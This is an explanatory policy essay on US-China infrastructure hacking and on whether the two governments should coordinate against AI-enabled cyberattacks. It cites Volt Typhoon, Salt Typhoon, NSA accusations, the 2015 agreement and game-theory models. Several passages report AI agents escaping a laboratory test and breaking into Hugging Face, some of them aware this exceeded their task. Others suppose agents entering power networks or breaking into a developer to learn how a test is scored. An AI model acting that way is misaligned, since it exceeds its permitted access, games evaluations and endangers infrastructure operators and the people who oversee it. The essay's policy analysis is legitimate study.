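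Suppose that agents being tested by a Chinese laboratory enter an American power company's network during a crisis over Taiwan. US investigators find a skilled and persistent intruder and trace some of the traffic to China. The laboratory may not know that its agents are responsible, and the Chinese government may never have heard of the test. Beijing could then truthfully deny involvement, but US officials might doubt the denial because Beijing has also denied involvement in earlier intrusions. Chinese officials would face the same problem if an American company's agents entered the network of a bank in Shanghai.

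Investigators could make the mistake worse by inferring the intruder's purpose from its target. US agencies inferred Volt Typhoon's purpose this way, but an AI agent may choose a target because of a bad guess. Some of OpenAI's agents thought Hugging Face might host the programs they had to exploit, and METR could not find out why they thought so. If an agent entered a waterworks on a similar guess, it would look like a saboteur, because a waterworks holds few secrets worth stealing.

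The agents' own records would be the best evidence that nobody had ordered the attack. METR needed more than a thousand of them to infer a motive, and OpenAI withheld some details from the published version to protect its intellectual property. A government trying to prove its innocence would have to obtain such records from the company and show them to a rival, which might then learn how the company's best models work. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September could carry an early warning, and common rules for laboratories could make escapes less likely, but neither would solve this problem. A government that had ordered an attack could also blame a runaway agent, an excuse that has been believable since July 2026.

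## What have the United States and China done to each other's infrastructure?

Hackers linked to the Chinese state have spent years inside the networks of American power, water, transport and telecom companies. There is strong evidence that some of them were preparing to disrupt those services. The United States has spied on China, but the evidence that it has prepared to sabotage Chinese infrastructure is much weaker. As far as outsiders can tell, neither country has cut off a vital service in the other. In 2015 the two governments agreed to restrict one kind of hacking, and Chinese intrusions fell for a while.

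### Volt Typhoon

Microsoft and several Western governments first described Volt Typhoon in May 2023. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports that the group had been breaking into organizations since mid-2021, on the US mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with large American military bases. Microsoft judged, with only "medium confidence", that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

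By February 2024, US agencies had investigated some of the break-ins themselves and were more confident. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, issued with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from four allied countries, confirmed intrusions mainly in communications, energy, transportation and water. The hackers had kept their access to some networks for at least five years, so they must have broken in well before mid-2021.

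The agencies decided that this was not ordinary spying partly because the hackers took little. The hackers explored each network, collected passwords, and then did almost nothing for long periods. They probably copied one organization's user account database from three servers over four years, which would have kept their stolen passwords up to date. Some victims were small organizations that provide vital services to larger ones or to important places, and these small organizations probably have few secrets a foreign government would want.

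The hackers also looked for routes to operational technology. In one confirmed case, they had moved into a control system and could have reached a second. The advisory is good evidence that the hackers wanted to be able to cause disruption, but a single case is weak evidence that they could have caused a national blackout.

US efforts to remove Volt Typhoon's tools have not stopped the group. In January 2024 the Justice Department announced that it had cleaned hundreds of hijacked routers that the group used to disguise its traffic. In October 2026 researchers described a replacement network called Silent Train, which relays traffic through a rapidly changing set of hijacked devices. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group used Silent Train to get into hundreds of infrastructure networks. The operation lasted three years and, according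 to unnamed sources, also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities (DiMolfetta, *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, 2026).

### Salt Typhoon

A second set of Chinese hackers, usually called Salt Typhoon, breaks into telecom companies to spy. In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries described these hackers' work in NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025). The hackers had been active since at least 2021 and concentrated on the large routers that carry telecom companies' traffic. They also broke into hotel and transport companies. The combined stolen data could let Chinese intelligence services follow people's communications and movements around the world.

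The advisory links the operations to three Chinese companies that sell cyber services to the Chinese military and the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. It also says the hackers had "considerable success" exploiting publicly known flaws, and that the agencies had not seen them use any zero-days. Prompt patching would therefore have stopped many of these break-ins, although the agencies did not know how the hackers had first entered some networks.

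In the United States, the Salt Typhoon hackers accessed calls and texts of senior officials and of people in the 2024 presidential campaigns. US officials were angry, but many regarded this as the kind of spying their own agencies do. In December 2025 the Trump administration paused plans for sanctions over the hacks because officials feared that sanctions would damage a trade deal, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*. Spying is harder to separate from sabotage than the US response suggests, since a hacker who can change a telecom company's routers to copy traffic could probably also stop it.

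Chinese hackers may be using AI for such work more often since the AI-run espionage campaign of 2025. US officials suspect that China-linked hackers used ARTEX in recent intrusions involving systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture (Bosch 2026, *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies*). Anyone can run ARTEX, so its use in an attack is weak evidence of who was behind it.

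### Beijing's denial and the Geneva meeting

China denies all of this. According to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said in April 2024 that Volt Typhoon was really a criminal ransomware group called Dark Power. Lin relied on a report by China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC), which accused US agencies and security companies of inventing the link to Beijing to get money from Congress.

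The claim that Volt Typhoon is a criminal ransomware group fits the evidence badly. Ransomware groups make money by locking computers and demanding payment, whereas Volt Typhoon stayed quiet in some networks for years. CVERC had also drawn on research about Dark Power by ThreatMon, an American company. When ThreatMon changed its report, CVERC claimed that US intelligence had pressured the company. ThreatMon denied this, according to The Record's *Chinese cyber agency accused of 'false and baseless' claims*.

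In October 2024, CVERC (2024) went further and called Volt Typhoon a "political farce" written and acted by the US government. It said American hackers had tools to make their attacks look like someone else's, and accused the United States of pre-positioning. Even if both accusations are true, they do not explain who was in the American networks. *China's Influence Ops*, by the American security company SentinelOne, argues that the report was partly meant to weaken support for US surveillance law and to help push Microsoft's products out of Chinese government offices.

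Chinese officials reportedly took a different position in private. In December 2024, about a dozen officials from the two countries met in Geneva. The Wall Street Journal reported four months later that Wang Lei, a senior cyber official in China's Foreign Ministry, had linked the infrastructure intrusions to American support for Taiwan. Wang did not say that China was responsible. The newspaper described his remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous" (quoted in Schneier 2025, *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*), but most of the American delegation took them as an admission and a warning to stay out of a war over Taiwan.

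The account comes from unnamed people, mostly current and former US officials, and China's Foreign Ministry rejected it. If it is accurate, the meeting also shows that the two sides saw the intrusions differently. The Americans reportedly said that Beijing did not seem to understand how dangerous pre-positioning was, or that Washington might treat it as an act of war. They also doubted that Xi Jinping and other leaders fully knew what the hackers were doing. If they were right, a government's own hackers could be another source of attacks that its leaders never ordered.

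### China's accusations against the NSA

In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security made one of its most serious accusations, that the NSA had broken into the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which generates the country's official time. Telecom networks, banks and power grids need closely matched clocks. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN warns in *China reports seizing solid evidence of US NSA cyber intrusion* (2025) that interference could cause power cuts and financial disorder.

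The ministry said it had evidence but gave none in its announcement (Fortune, 2025). China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, published a technical account the same day, reproduced in Huanqiu's *铁证如山!美方网攻我国授时中心过程公布*. According to CNCERT, the attackers began in March 2022 by spying on more than ten employees through a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service. They stole the login for an office computer from a network administrator's phone and used that login more than 80 times between April and August 2023. Over the following year they installed hacking tools, moved to other machines and stole data.

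CNCERT blames the NSA mainly because one of the tools closely resembles DanderSpritz, an NSA hacking platform. The resemblance is suggestive, but hackers calling themselves the Shadow Brokers published DanderSpritz in 2017, so others could have copied it. CNCERT released some addresses of servers the attackers allegedly used. It did not release samples of the malicious code, according to Nextgov/FCW's *China accuses NSA of multi-year hack targeting its national time systems* (2025), and outside researchers would need those to check the comparison.

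China's claim of sabotage is weaker than its claim of spying. CGTN says the NSA tried to implant the means to "paralyze or destroy" a high-precision timing system. CNCERT says only that the attackers attempted to attack that system, and the techniques it describes in detail were for gaining access and stealing data. State media also reported 42 types of "cyber weapons", but CNCERT's count includes individual software modules and malicious files. The NSA told Nextgov/FCW that it neither confirms nor denies such allegations. The US embassy in Beijing responded by calling China the most persistent threat to American networks but did not address the accusation.

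Other evidence of American spying on China is firmer. Documents that former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the agency had broken into servers at Huawei, a Chinese telecom equipment maker. In 2022 China's Pangu Lab used the Shadow Brokers' leak to link the NSA to a hacking operation that lasted over ten years and had more than 287 targets in 45 countries (Schneier, *Details of an NSA Hacking Operation*, 2022). That year, Chinese investigators also accused the NSA of hacking a university in Xi'an that does military research. According to Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, they said one aim was to control core equipment in Chinese infrastructure.

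The New York Times reported in 2019 that American hackers had placed potentially crippling code in Russia's power grid, a claim President Trump denied. The US military has probably made comparable plans for China, but nobody has published proof that it has put such code there.

| Accusation | Position of the accused | Strength of the public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Volt Typhoon entered US infrastructure for the Chinese state | Denied | Strong |
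| Its purpose was to prepare for disruption | Denied | Fairly strong, but inferred from behavior |
| Salt Typhoon spied on telecom networks for the Chinese state | Denied | Strong |
| The NSA broke into Huawei | No official confirmation | Strong, from leaked NSA documents |
| The NSA broke into the time center | Neither confirmed nor denied | Moderate, without an independent check |
| The NSA tried to sabotage the timing system | Neither confirmed nor denied | Weak |

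### President Trump's remarks

On the flight home from a summit in Beijing on May 15, 2026, reporters asked President Trump whether he had raised Chinese cyberattacks with Xi. Trump said that he had, and that Xi had talked about American attacks in China. "What they do, we do too," he added, according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026).

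When a reporter asked Trump whether he meant spying or infrastructure, he said spying. When asked about Chinese code in American infrastructure, he first replied, "you don't know that", then called it "very possible" and said "we're doing things to them". He also said he had told the Chinese that the United States did "a lot of stuff" to them that they did not know about.

Defense One's *Trump says he and Xi talked US, Chinese cyberattacks, spying* (2026) suggests that Xi tacitly confirmed what lower officials deny. The transcript gives little support for that, because Trump describes Xi making an accusation, not an admission. CSIS reads Trump's remarks as an American concession that the two countries behave alike in cyberspace. That reading holds for spying, which Trump plainly admitted. His answer on infrastructure was too vague to establish that American hackers have pre-positioned themselves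 in Chinese power or water systems, though Chinese officials may well take it as an admission that they have.

The remarks could also make it harder for US diplomats to demand that China withdraw its hackers from American infrastructure, because Beijing can now answer that the American president considers the hacking mutual. *Cyber Redlines and China* (Vish, 2026) had argued that efforts to get the hackers out should start at the summit and continue afterward.

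### The agreement of 2015

In the early 2010s, American companies complained that Chinese military hackers were stealing their designs and business plans to help Chinese competitors. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese officers with hacking companies including U.S. Steel and Westinghouse. By September 2015 the Obama administration was preparing sanctions, and Xi was about to visit Washington. Beijing sent a senior security official to negotiate, and on September 25 the two presidents announced an agreement.

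Each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property, including trade secrets and confidential business information, to give companies or industries a competitive advantage. They also promised to respond to each other's requests for help investigating cybercrime. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how well this worked, with a hotline for problems between meetings.

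The agreement banned theft meant to benefit companies, but did not cover ordinary espionage. Chinese hackers could still steal the plans of a fighter aircraft for their air force, but not those of a turbine for a Chinese manufacturer. Nor would the agreement have forbidden a recent theft from a US government agency, in which hackers whom US officials linked to China took the background-check records of about 21.5 million people.

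The agreement also did not ban pre-positioning or attacks on infrastructure. The New York Times had reported before the summit that negotiators were discussing a promise that neither country would be the first to cripple the other's infrastructure in peacetime, but the presidents only welcomed a UN report that included a voluntary norm on such attacks.

Chinese hacking of companies did fall. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye published a study of 72 groups that it believed worked in China or for Chinese interests. FireEye had found 262 break-ins by these groups since early 2013, and the number of active break-ins had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement cannot explain all of it.

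American pressure may explain more of the decline in commercial theft than the wording of the promise does. The decline began soon after the charges against the five officers, before the threat of sanctions. Changes inside China could have had the same effect. Xi was reorganizing the military and fighting corruption, and some military hackers had apparently been working for private clients on the side. Bringing them under central control would have reduced commercial theft even without American pressure.

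The hackers may also have become better at hiding, and FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected. Much of the work moved from the military to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were generally more careful. CrowdStrike reported attempts to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the agreement, starting the day after it was announced. In 2017 researchers disclosed that Chinese hackers had been reaching companies through their IT suppliers, a route that individual victims could easily miss. Part of the measured fall therefore probably reflects a move to less visible methods, but the fall was so large that a real reduction in commercial theft also seems likely.

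Both governments repeated the promise in October 2017, but relations soon worsened. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative accused China of continuing to steal trade secrets, as part of the case for new tariffs. That November Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. In December the United States charged two Chinese hackers who had allegedly worked with the Ministry of State Security to steal from companies in at least a dozen countries. China denied the charges. Neither government formally ended the agreement, but the regular meetings stopped.

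The agreement had no inspectors and no procedure for deciding whether a theft was commercial. The main deterrent against violating it was the threat of American sanctions, which became much less effective once the two countries were in a trade war.

### Does each side want the other's infrastructure at risk?

The 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets may be a poor guide to infrastructure. The United States maintained that it did not steal trade secrets for its companies, so it gave up almost nothing by making the promise. Access to a rival's power grid is different, because both militaries may want it. China could use such access to delay American forces on their way to Taiwan, or to make Americans doubt that the island was worth defending. The Trump administration's cyber strategy also relies on offensive operations to deter adversaries, according to CSIS. If each government sees weaknesses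 in the other's infrastructure as a military asset, it has little reason to help repair them.

This objection is strong against any plan for the two countries to secure each other's grids, but weaker against cooperation on attacks that neither government ordered. A foothold is useful to a government only if that government decides when to use it. If a criminal or a runaway AI agent caused a blackout and Washington blamed Beijing, China could face retaliation at a time it did not choose, and would have gained nothing. The United States and the Soviet Union recognized a similar danger in 1971. Although they kept thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other, they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might detonate one and risk a war.

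The argument fails when a measure that stops criminals also takes away a state's own access. State hackers, thieves and AI agents can all use the same flaw in a common router. If an intelligence agency reports the flaw, the manufacturer can patch it, but the agency loses a way in. The NSA faced this choice with a flaw in Windows, which it reportedly used to gather intelligence for years before warning Microsoft. After the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's exploit for the flaw in 2017, other hackers built it into WannaCry, malicious code that disrupted British hospitals and infected computers at nearly 30,000 organizations in China, according to the Chinese security company Qihoo 360. A month after WannaCry, NotPetya used the same exploit and harmed organizations around the world.

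Footholds also make mistaken blame more likely. If investigators find Volt Typhoon in a power company's network after a blackout, they will probably blame China even if someone else caused it. China's hackers might have collected evidence that would clear China, but Chinese officials couldn't use it without admitting that the hackers were in the network. American officials would have the same problem if their hackers were found in Shanghai's grid after a blackout.

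A government planning an attack might welcome confusion about who caused an outage. China has good reason in peacetime to help Washington identify a criminal group or a runaway AI agent. But just before a war over Taiwan, it might prefer American officials to spend a day unsure who had cut the power on Guam. Washington would know this, so it might distrust an honest Chinese warning even though it would need one most at that point.

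## Does either country need the other to be safe?

Each country can do a lot to protect itself, mostly by making its own infrastructure harder to attack. But neither can decide how companies in the other test and release AI models, and a dangerous model released in either country can do harm in both. The two governments therefore have good reason to cooperate against criminals and runaway AI agents, but much less reason to expect restraint from each other.

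### The argument for coordination

The usual argument goes like this:

1. Both countries could suffer serious harm from an AI-enabled attack on their infrastructure.
2. Some of the possible attackers are people or AI agents that neither government controls.
3. The danger that those attackers pose to one country depends partly on how well the other controls its AI developers.
4. Each country would therefore be safer if the other had better controls, and has a reason to help bring them about.

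Few people dispute that both countries are exposed to AI-enabled cyberattacks. Capelouto (2026), in *Why we can’t rely on governments to handle AI safety*, quotes the US-China technology specialist Samm Sacks as saying that "cyber vulnerabilities don’t map neatly onto state borders". Even though Jake Sullivan worked to keep the United States ahead of China in AI as President Biden's national security adviser, he warns in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that terrorist groups could use AI to paralyze critical infrastructure in either country.

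The claim that one country's safety depends on the other's controls needs more support. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, warns of "safety arbitrage", in which attackers look for the least restrictive AI model in either country. Something like this has already happened among ARTEX users, many of whom chose Chinese models that did not visibly refuse their requests. OpenAI can train its models to refuse attackers' requests, but the attackers can then use DeepSeek's models.

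China's safety also depends on the United States. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an American laboratory, and they could have attacked a Chinese company instead. *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026) concludes that closed models are not inherently safer than open ones.

University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) points out that the United States can have a security interest in Chinese AI safety without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing down. This does not show that talks would work. Talks would add little if Chinese regulators were going to tighten their controls anyway, and might add nothing if the regulators were determined not to.

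### An invented example

Suppose that an AI model capable of breaking into hardened networks could leak from either of two countries, because thieves steal it or a company releases it without enough testing. Suppose also that the chance of a leak is 2% a year in country A and 10% in country B. These numbers are invented and are not estimates for the United States or China.

If the two risks are independent, the chance that neither country has a leak is 0.98 × 0.90, or 88.2%. The chance of at least one leak is therefore 11.8%.

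| Change | A's risk | B's risk | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 10% | 11.8% |
| A halves its own risk | 1% | 10% | 10.9% |
| B halves its own risk | 2% | 5% | 6.9% |
| Both halve their risk | 1% | 5% | 6.0% |
| A eliminates its own risk | 0% | 10% | 10.0% |

Halving the risk from A would lower A's overall risk by 0.9 percentage points, while halving the risk from B would lower it by 4.9 points. Even perfect controls in A would leave a 10% risk from B. A might therefore get more safety for its money by helping B than by further improving its own controls.

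B also gains 4.9 points by halving its own risk. But if B considered the necessary controls as bad as 6 points of added risk, it would refuse to introduce them, even though the two countries together would gain 9.8 points. Both could be better off if A paid part of the cost or offered something else B wanted, so this part of the benefit depends on coordination.

The calculation assumes that only two countries matter. If a third country had a 5% risk, the total risk would be 16.2%, and it would still be 10.7% after A and B each halved theirs. Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese scholar responding to Chan, makes this point in general terms and calls cooperation between the two countries necessary but "far from sufficient". But the United States and China develop most of the leading models, so they are the obvious place to start.

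A bigger weakness is that the example treats leaks as accidents, when Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models on purpose. For these models, the chance of a leak is effectively 100%, so it is more useful to ask how long the companies can delay publication while defenders repair their systems. Each government could also easily assume that it is country A, since American officials can point to China's open-weight models and Chinese officials can point to the agents that escaped from OpenAI.

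### Restraint and joint defense

The two countries find it harder to restrain themselves than to defend against someone else. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, helps explain why.

In the table below, each government decides whether to prepare attacks on the other's infrastructure. The first number in each cell is the American result and the second is the Chinese one, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

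| | China holds back | China prepares attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US prepares attacks** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets a higher payoff by preparing attacks, whatever the other does. Both therefore prepare and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

The 4 stands for the advantage of being the only side able to strike. A war game in CSIS's *Red Kraken* illustrates this advantage. Disrupting American ports for three days could delay troops and ammunition while leaders in Washington tried to work out whether a war was starting. The delay would benefit China even if the attack caused no permanent damage.

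People often describe the AI race the same way. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) reports hearing Americans argue that the United States can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't.

Countries that face a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly can sometimes escape it, because each can punish the other for cheating. To do that, they have to notice the cheating. Volt Typhoon stayed in some American networks for at least five years, so a promise to hold back would be hard to check.

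Now suppose that each government decides whether to join in controls against criminals and runaway agents.

| | China joins | China stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **US joins** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US stays out** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Only the 3s and 4s have changed places. Each country now does best when both join, because attackers then have no easy alternative. A country that joins alone does worst, because it pays for the controls and perhaps reveals something about its models, while attackers switch to the other country's models. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone.

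In a stag hunt, the right choice depends on trust. If the numbers measured actual benefits, the United States should join whenever it thought China was more than 50% likely to join too. In the prisoner's dilemma, preparing attacks is always worth one point more than holding back, however much the countries trust each other.

Whether joint controls are a stag hunt depends on what each country must give up. Sharing the names of known criminal groups requires little sacrifice, and neither country gains much by refusing. Delaying a new model, or keeping its weights private, can lose a company customers and set a country back in the AI race. If each country would do best by staying out while the other adopts the controls, the game turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. Consistent with this, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) argue in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that the two countries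 are not ready to slow down but still have plenty to discuss.

Attacks that one government orders against the other fit the prisoner's dilemma. Attacks by criminals and terrorists are closest to the stag hunt, since neither government gains when a gang shuts down a hospital. The exception is a government that tolerates gangs as long as they attack only foreigners.

Controlling AI agents that act without orders is also mostly a stag hunt, because neither government wants its companies' agents to start a crisis. But careful testing takes time, so a developer that skips it may get ahead, and its government may be tempted to allow this.

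The two countries may or may not share an interest in stopping attacks that spread beyond their target. Fei (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Talk About Worms*, warns about adaptive worms, malicious programs that would copy themselves from network to network and use AI to change their methods as they spread. If criminals released one, both countries would want to stop it. But a military might want one as a weapon, despite the risk to its own country. NotPetya, for example, harmed companies in Russia, the country blamed for it.

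### Hardening at home

Either country could instead try to protect itself alone. The table gives a rough judgment of five ways to do so. The firewall is an option only for China.

| Approach | Rival state | Criminals and terrorists | Agents without orders | Attacks that spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening at home | Helps, though a state can be patient | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Threat of retaliation | Helps in peacetime, less in a crisis | Little effect | Little effect | Helps only if a state is responsible |
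| Technical lead | Helps | Delays them | May increase the danger | Gives time to repair flaws |
| Threat to sabotage AI projects | Could prevent or start a conflict | Little effect | Helps only if it stops a risky project | Little effect |
| National firewall | Helps somewhat | Helps against those abroad | Helps against foreign agents | Slows them at the border |

Hardening means making systems more difficult to break into and easier to restore. It is the only approach in the table that helps against every source of attack. A pump that nobody can reach from the internet is safe from both a foreign army's hackers and an AI agent that its operator no longer controls, and its owner doesn't need to identify the attacker. Hardening requires no trust between Beijing and Washington, and it still works if talks fail. A government whose grid can survive an attack is also under less pressure to retaliate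 before it knows who was responsible.

*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that security specialists think established methods can largely control the danger from AI agents. The evidence partly supports this view. Strong protections have defeated GPT-6 Astra in testing and blocked parts of some ARTEX attacks.

But many operators don't have those protections and won't get them soon. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, expects automation to make defensive tools cheaper, but doubts that they will reach weaker American operators without more money and higher standards. The Trump administration is instead cutting cybersecurity spending. CSIS also found that the federal government needs to get better at handling cyberattacks much smaller than the ones it fears, particularly by improving central leadership and coordination between agencies.

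Foreign help is less useful for hardening infrastructure than it is against leaks. China can't hire a security specialist for a water company in Ohio. The two governments can pursue hardening and talks at the same time, because the work requires different people. If they could spend a year on only one, hardening would probably do more for both countries.

### Threatening to retaliate

A government can also deter attacks by threatening to respond with sanctions, a cyberattack of its own or military force. Such threats are well suited to deterring a rival state. The US and Chinese governments both have a great deal to lose, which may be one reason neither is known to have cut off a vital service in the other country. Another may be that neither has ever seen enough to gain from an attack.

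Deterrence has not stopped Chinese hackers from getting into position to attack critical infrastructure. According to ThreatBeat's *Closing the Frontier AI Gap*, Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, blames inconsistent American strategy, signals and resolve, and thinks the United States has always had the capability it needed. If Joyce is right, Washington could deter them better without Beijing's agreement, for instance by stating more clearly how it would respond to an intrusion into the grid.

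Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. A threat to retaliate is less of a deterrent to an attacker who expects to stay hidden, because the victim won't know whom to punish. The threat is also weakest just before a war, when a government may already have decided to accept retaliation.

Deterrence works poorly against actors other than states. Alvin Graylin and Paul Triolo argued in *MIT Technology Review* in January 2025 that rogue actors are the greater danger because states can be deterred, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki. A terrorist group may have no power grid to threaten. An AI agent has nothing to lose in the ordinary sense, and OpenAI's agents kept attacking Hugging Face even though many of them had noted that this went beyond their task.

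Washington could try to close this gap by announcing that it would hold Beijing responsible for any attack from Chinese territory, including one by a private company's AI agents. Beijing would then have a strong reason to supervise its laboratories. But the policy would commit the United States to punishing China for an accident, possibly before the laboratory responsible knew what its agents had done.

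### Staying ahead in AI

The Trump administration relies heavily on keeping a technical lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20, 2026, that American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* explains that the administration also hopes to keep control over increasingly powerful AI by having much of the world run American models on American chips.

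Some people who are far more worried about AI than Bessent also want the US to keep its lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk" (ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)). Two guests on The Trajectory, a podcast about advanced AI, go further, arguing that trusting China is dangerous and that slowing its progress may be vital to making AI safe.

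The main tool is export controls on chips. Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train frontier models and to run many agents at once, so a country with fewer chips should fall behind on both. Bessent said the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy was the H200, which he called second-tier. Chinese companies had also been renting computing power in data centers abroad, and the Commerce Department moved to restrict that the same week.

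A lead in AI can protect infrastructure because whoever has the best model can search for flaws before others can, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Chip controls might lengthen the time before open-weight models catch up. That would help Chinese hospitals too, since criminals anywhere could be waiting for the next open-weight model.

But a lead helps only to the extent that defenders finish repairs in time, and most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers were still unpatched in November. Before the September summit, American officials feared a future Chinese model with Mythos's hacking ability, according to TNW's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*. Moonshot released such a model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, within weeks.

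A lead in AI does not prevent escapes from the leader's own laboratories, like the one in July, and racing to keep the lead may make them more likely. Some Chinese executives doubt that their own models are capable enough to cause such an incident. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace". If the leader's warnings make the other country hurry, both countries will be in more danger.

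Critics also say that the controls backfire. Graylin and Triolo argued that the controls push China toward making its own chips, and noted that even Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary who had enforced them, had used the words "fool's errand". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* blames the controls on a belief that whoever first builds something close to human-level AI wins everything. Bessent gave each side some support when he said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, but that it was probably many years behind.

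China can't use this approach at present, because it is not in the lead. Its version is to become self-sufficient and catch up.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed a harsher kind of deterrence. They expect that if a state came close to building AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals could start by spying on it, then use hacking to disrupt the model's training, and as a last resort bomb the data centers. If every government knows this, none should try to build such AI. The three call this deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

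The proposal has several advantages. Data centers are large, expensive and easy to find, so the threat is believable. The proposal needs no treaty or inspectors, and it gives the weaker side in the AI race a way to protect itself. It might also stop a reckless project that was about to lose control of its model.

The threat of sabotage is a poor defense for power grids and banks because it is aimed at states seeking dominance, and a criminal group with an open-weight model has no large project to sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept this and propose separate measures to keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists. They think rival powers share an interest in those measures, so their view here is close to the argument for coordination.

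The approach could also make accidents more dangerous. Suppose an American company's agents break into a Chinese AI developer to learn how a test is scored, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If Chinese officials expect sabotage to begin with hacking, they may think the sabotage has started. A government that wanted to stop a data center might also attack its electricity supply, which could black out the surrounding city.

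### Relying on the firewall

The Great Firewall gives China one protection that the United States lacks. This system of filters monitors internet traffic crossing China's borders and blocks many foreign websites and services. At a meeting in 2026, American delegates warned senior Chinese officials not to rely on the firewall against AI, according to Nikkei Asia. One person familiar with the talks said that China's leaders seemed "overly confident that their internet firewall protects them" (quoted by TNW).

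That is an anonymous remark about what other people believe, and no Chinese official is known to have made the argument in public. But the argument has some merit, because China can filter or cut foreign connections during an attack more easily than the United States can. Chinese organizations also use different software in some areas, which is why the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 hardly affected them. An agent working from abroad still has to send its traffic across the border, so TNW overstates the case when it writes that the firewall does nothing to a swarm of agents.

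The firewall does not protect against attackers who are already inside it. Intruders can hijack computers in China and work from there, and malicious code can arrive through a foreign supplier or a Chinese company's overseas office. WannaCry spread widely in China despite the firewall. The firewall offers no protection against a Chinese criminal using a Chinese model, or an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory in Beijing.

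Using separate software can also expose much of one country's population to the same flaw. In September 2026 the California security company Calif described "WeWorm", a simulated breach of WeChat, the app that much of China uses for daily life. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that WeChat's owner, Tencent, has dealt with the danger. A flaw in an app like WeChat could affect a far larger share of the population than a flaw in any single American app.

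Chinese officials may be less confident that a firewall is enough than the American delegates thought. In the same month Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on the dangers of AI that put cyber threats second, behind threats to social stability. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the Communist Party's journal *Qiushi* warned in November that AI could develop goals that conflict with people's expectations and threaten human survival.

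### Could Beijing use talks to win concessions?

Critics of coordination mostly accept that the two countries share some dangers, but they doubt that Beijing would negotiate about those dangers without bringing in other issues. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who studies Chinese AI policy, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that China can use its willingness to talk as a bargaining chip and refuse to talk when it is angry. She also saw little agreement between the governments on whether advanced AI posed major risks, although the *Qiushi* article suggests that this gap may be closing.

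Some evidence supports the worry about concessions. Nikkei reported that before the September summit, Washington's first concern was AI-directed cyberattacks, while Beijing wanted to revisit chip controls. Before the May summit, Chan had similarly expected Xi to seek a limit on American efforts to hold back Chinese AI (Hass and Chan, *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*).

So far Beijing doesn't seem to have got what it wanted. The Commerce Department tightened the chip controls the same week Trump and Xi met in November. This suggests that Washington can talk without loosening those controls, at least while the talks remain modest. A more ambitious agreement might require larger concessions. China might also have little interest in one. TNW points out that a government that feels confident has less reason to trade its advantages for monitoring it never asked for.

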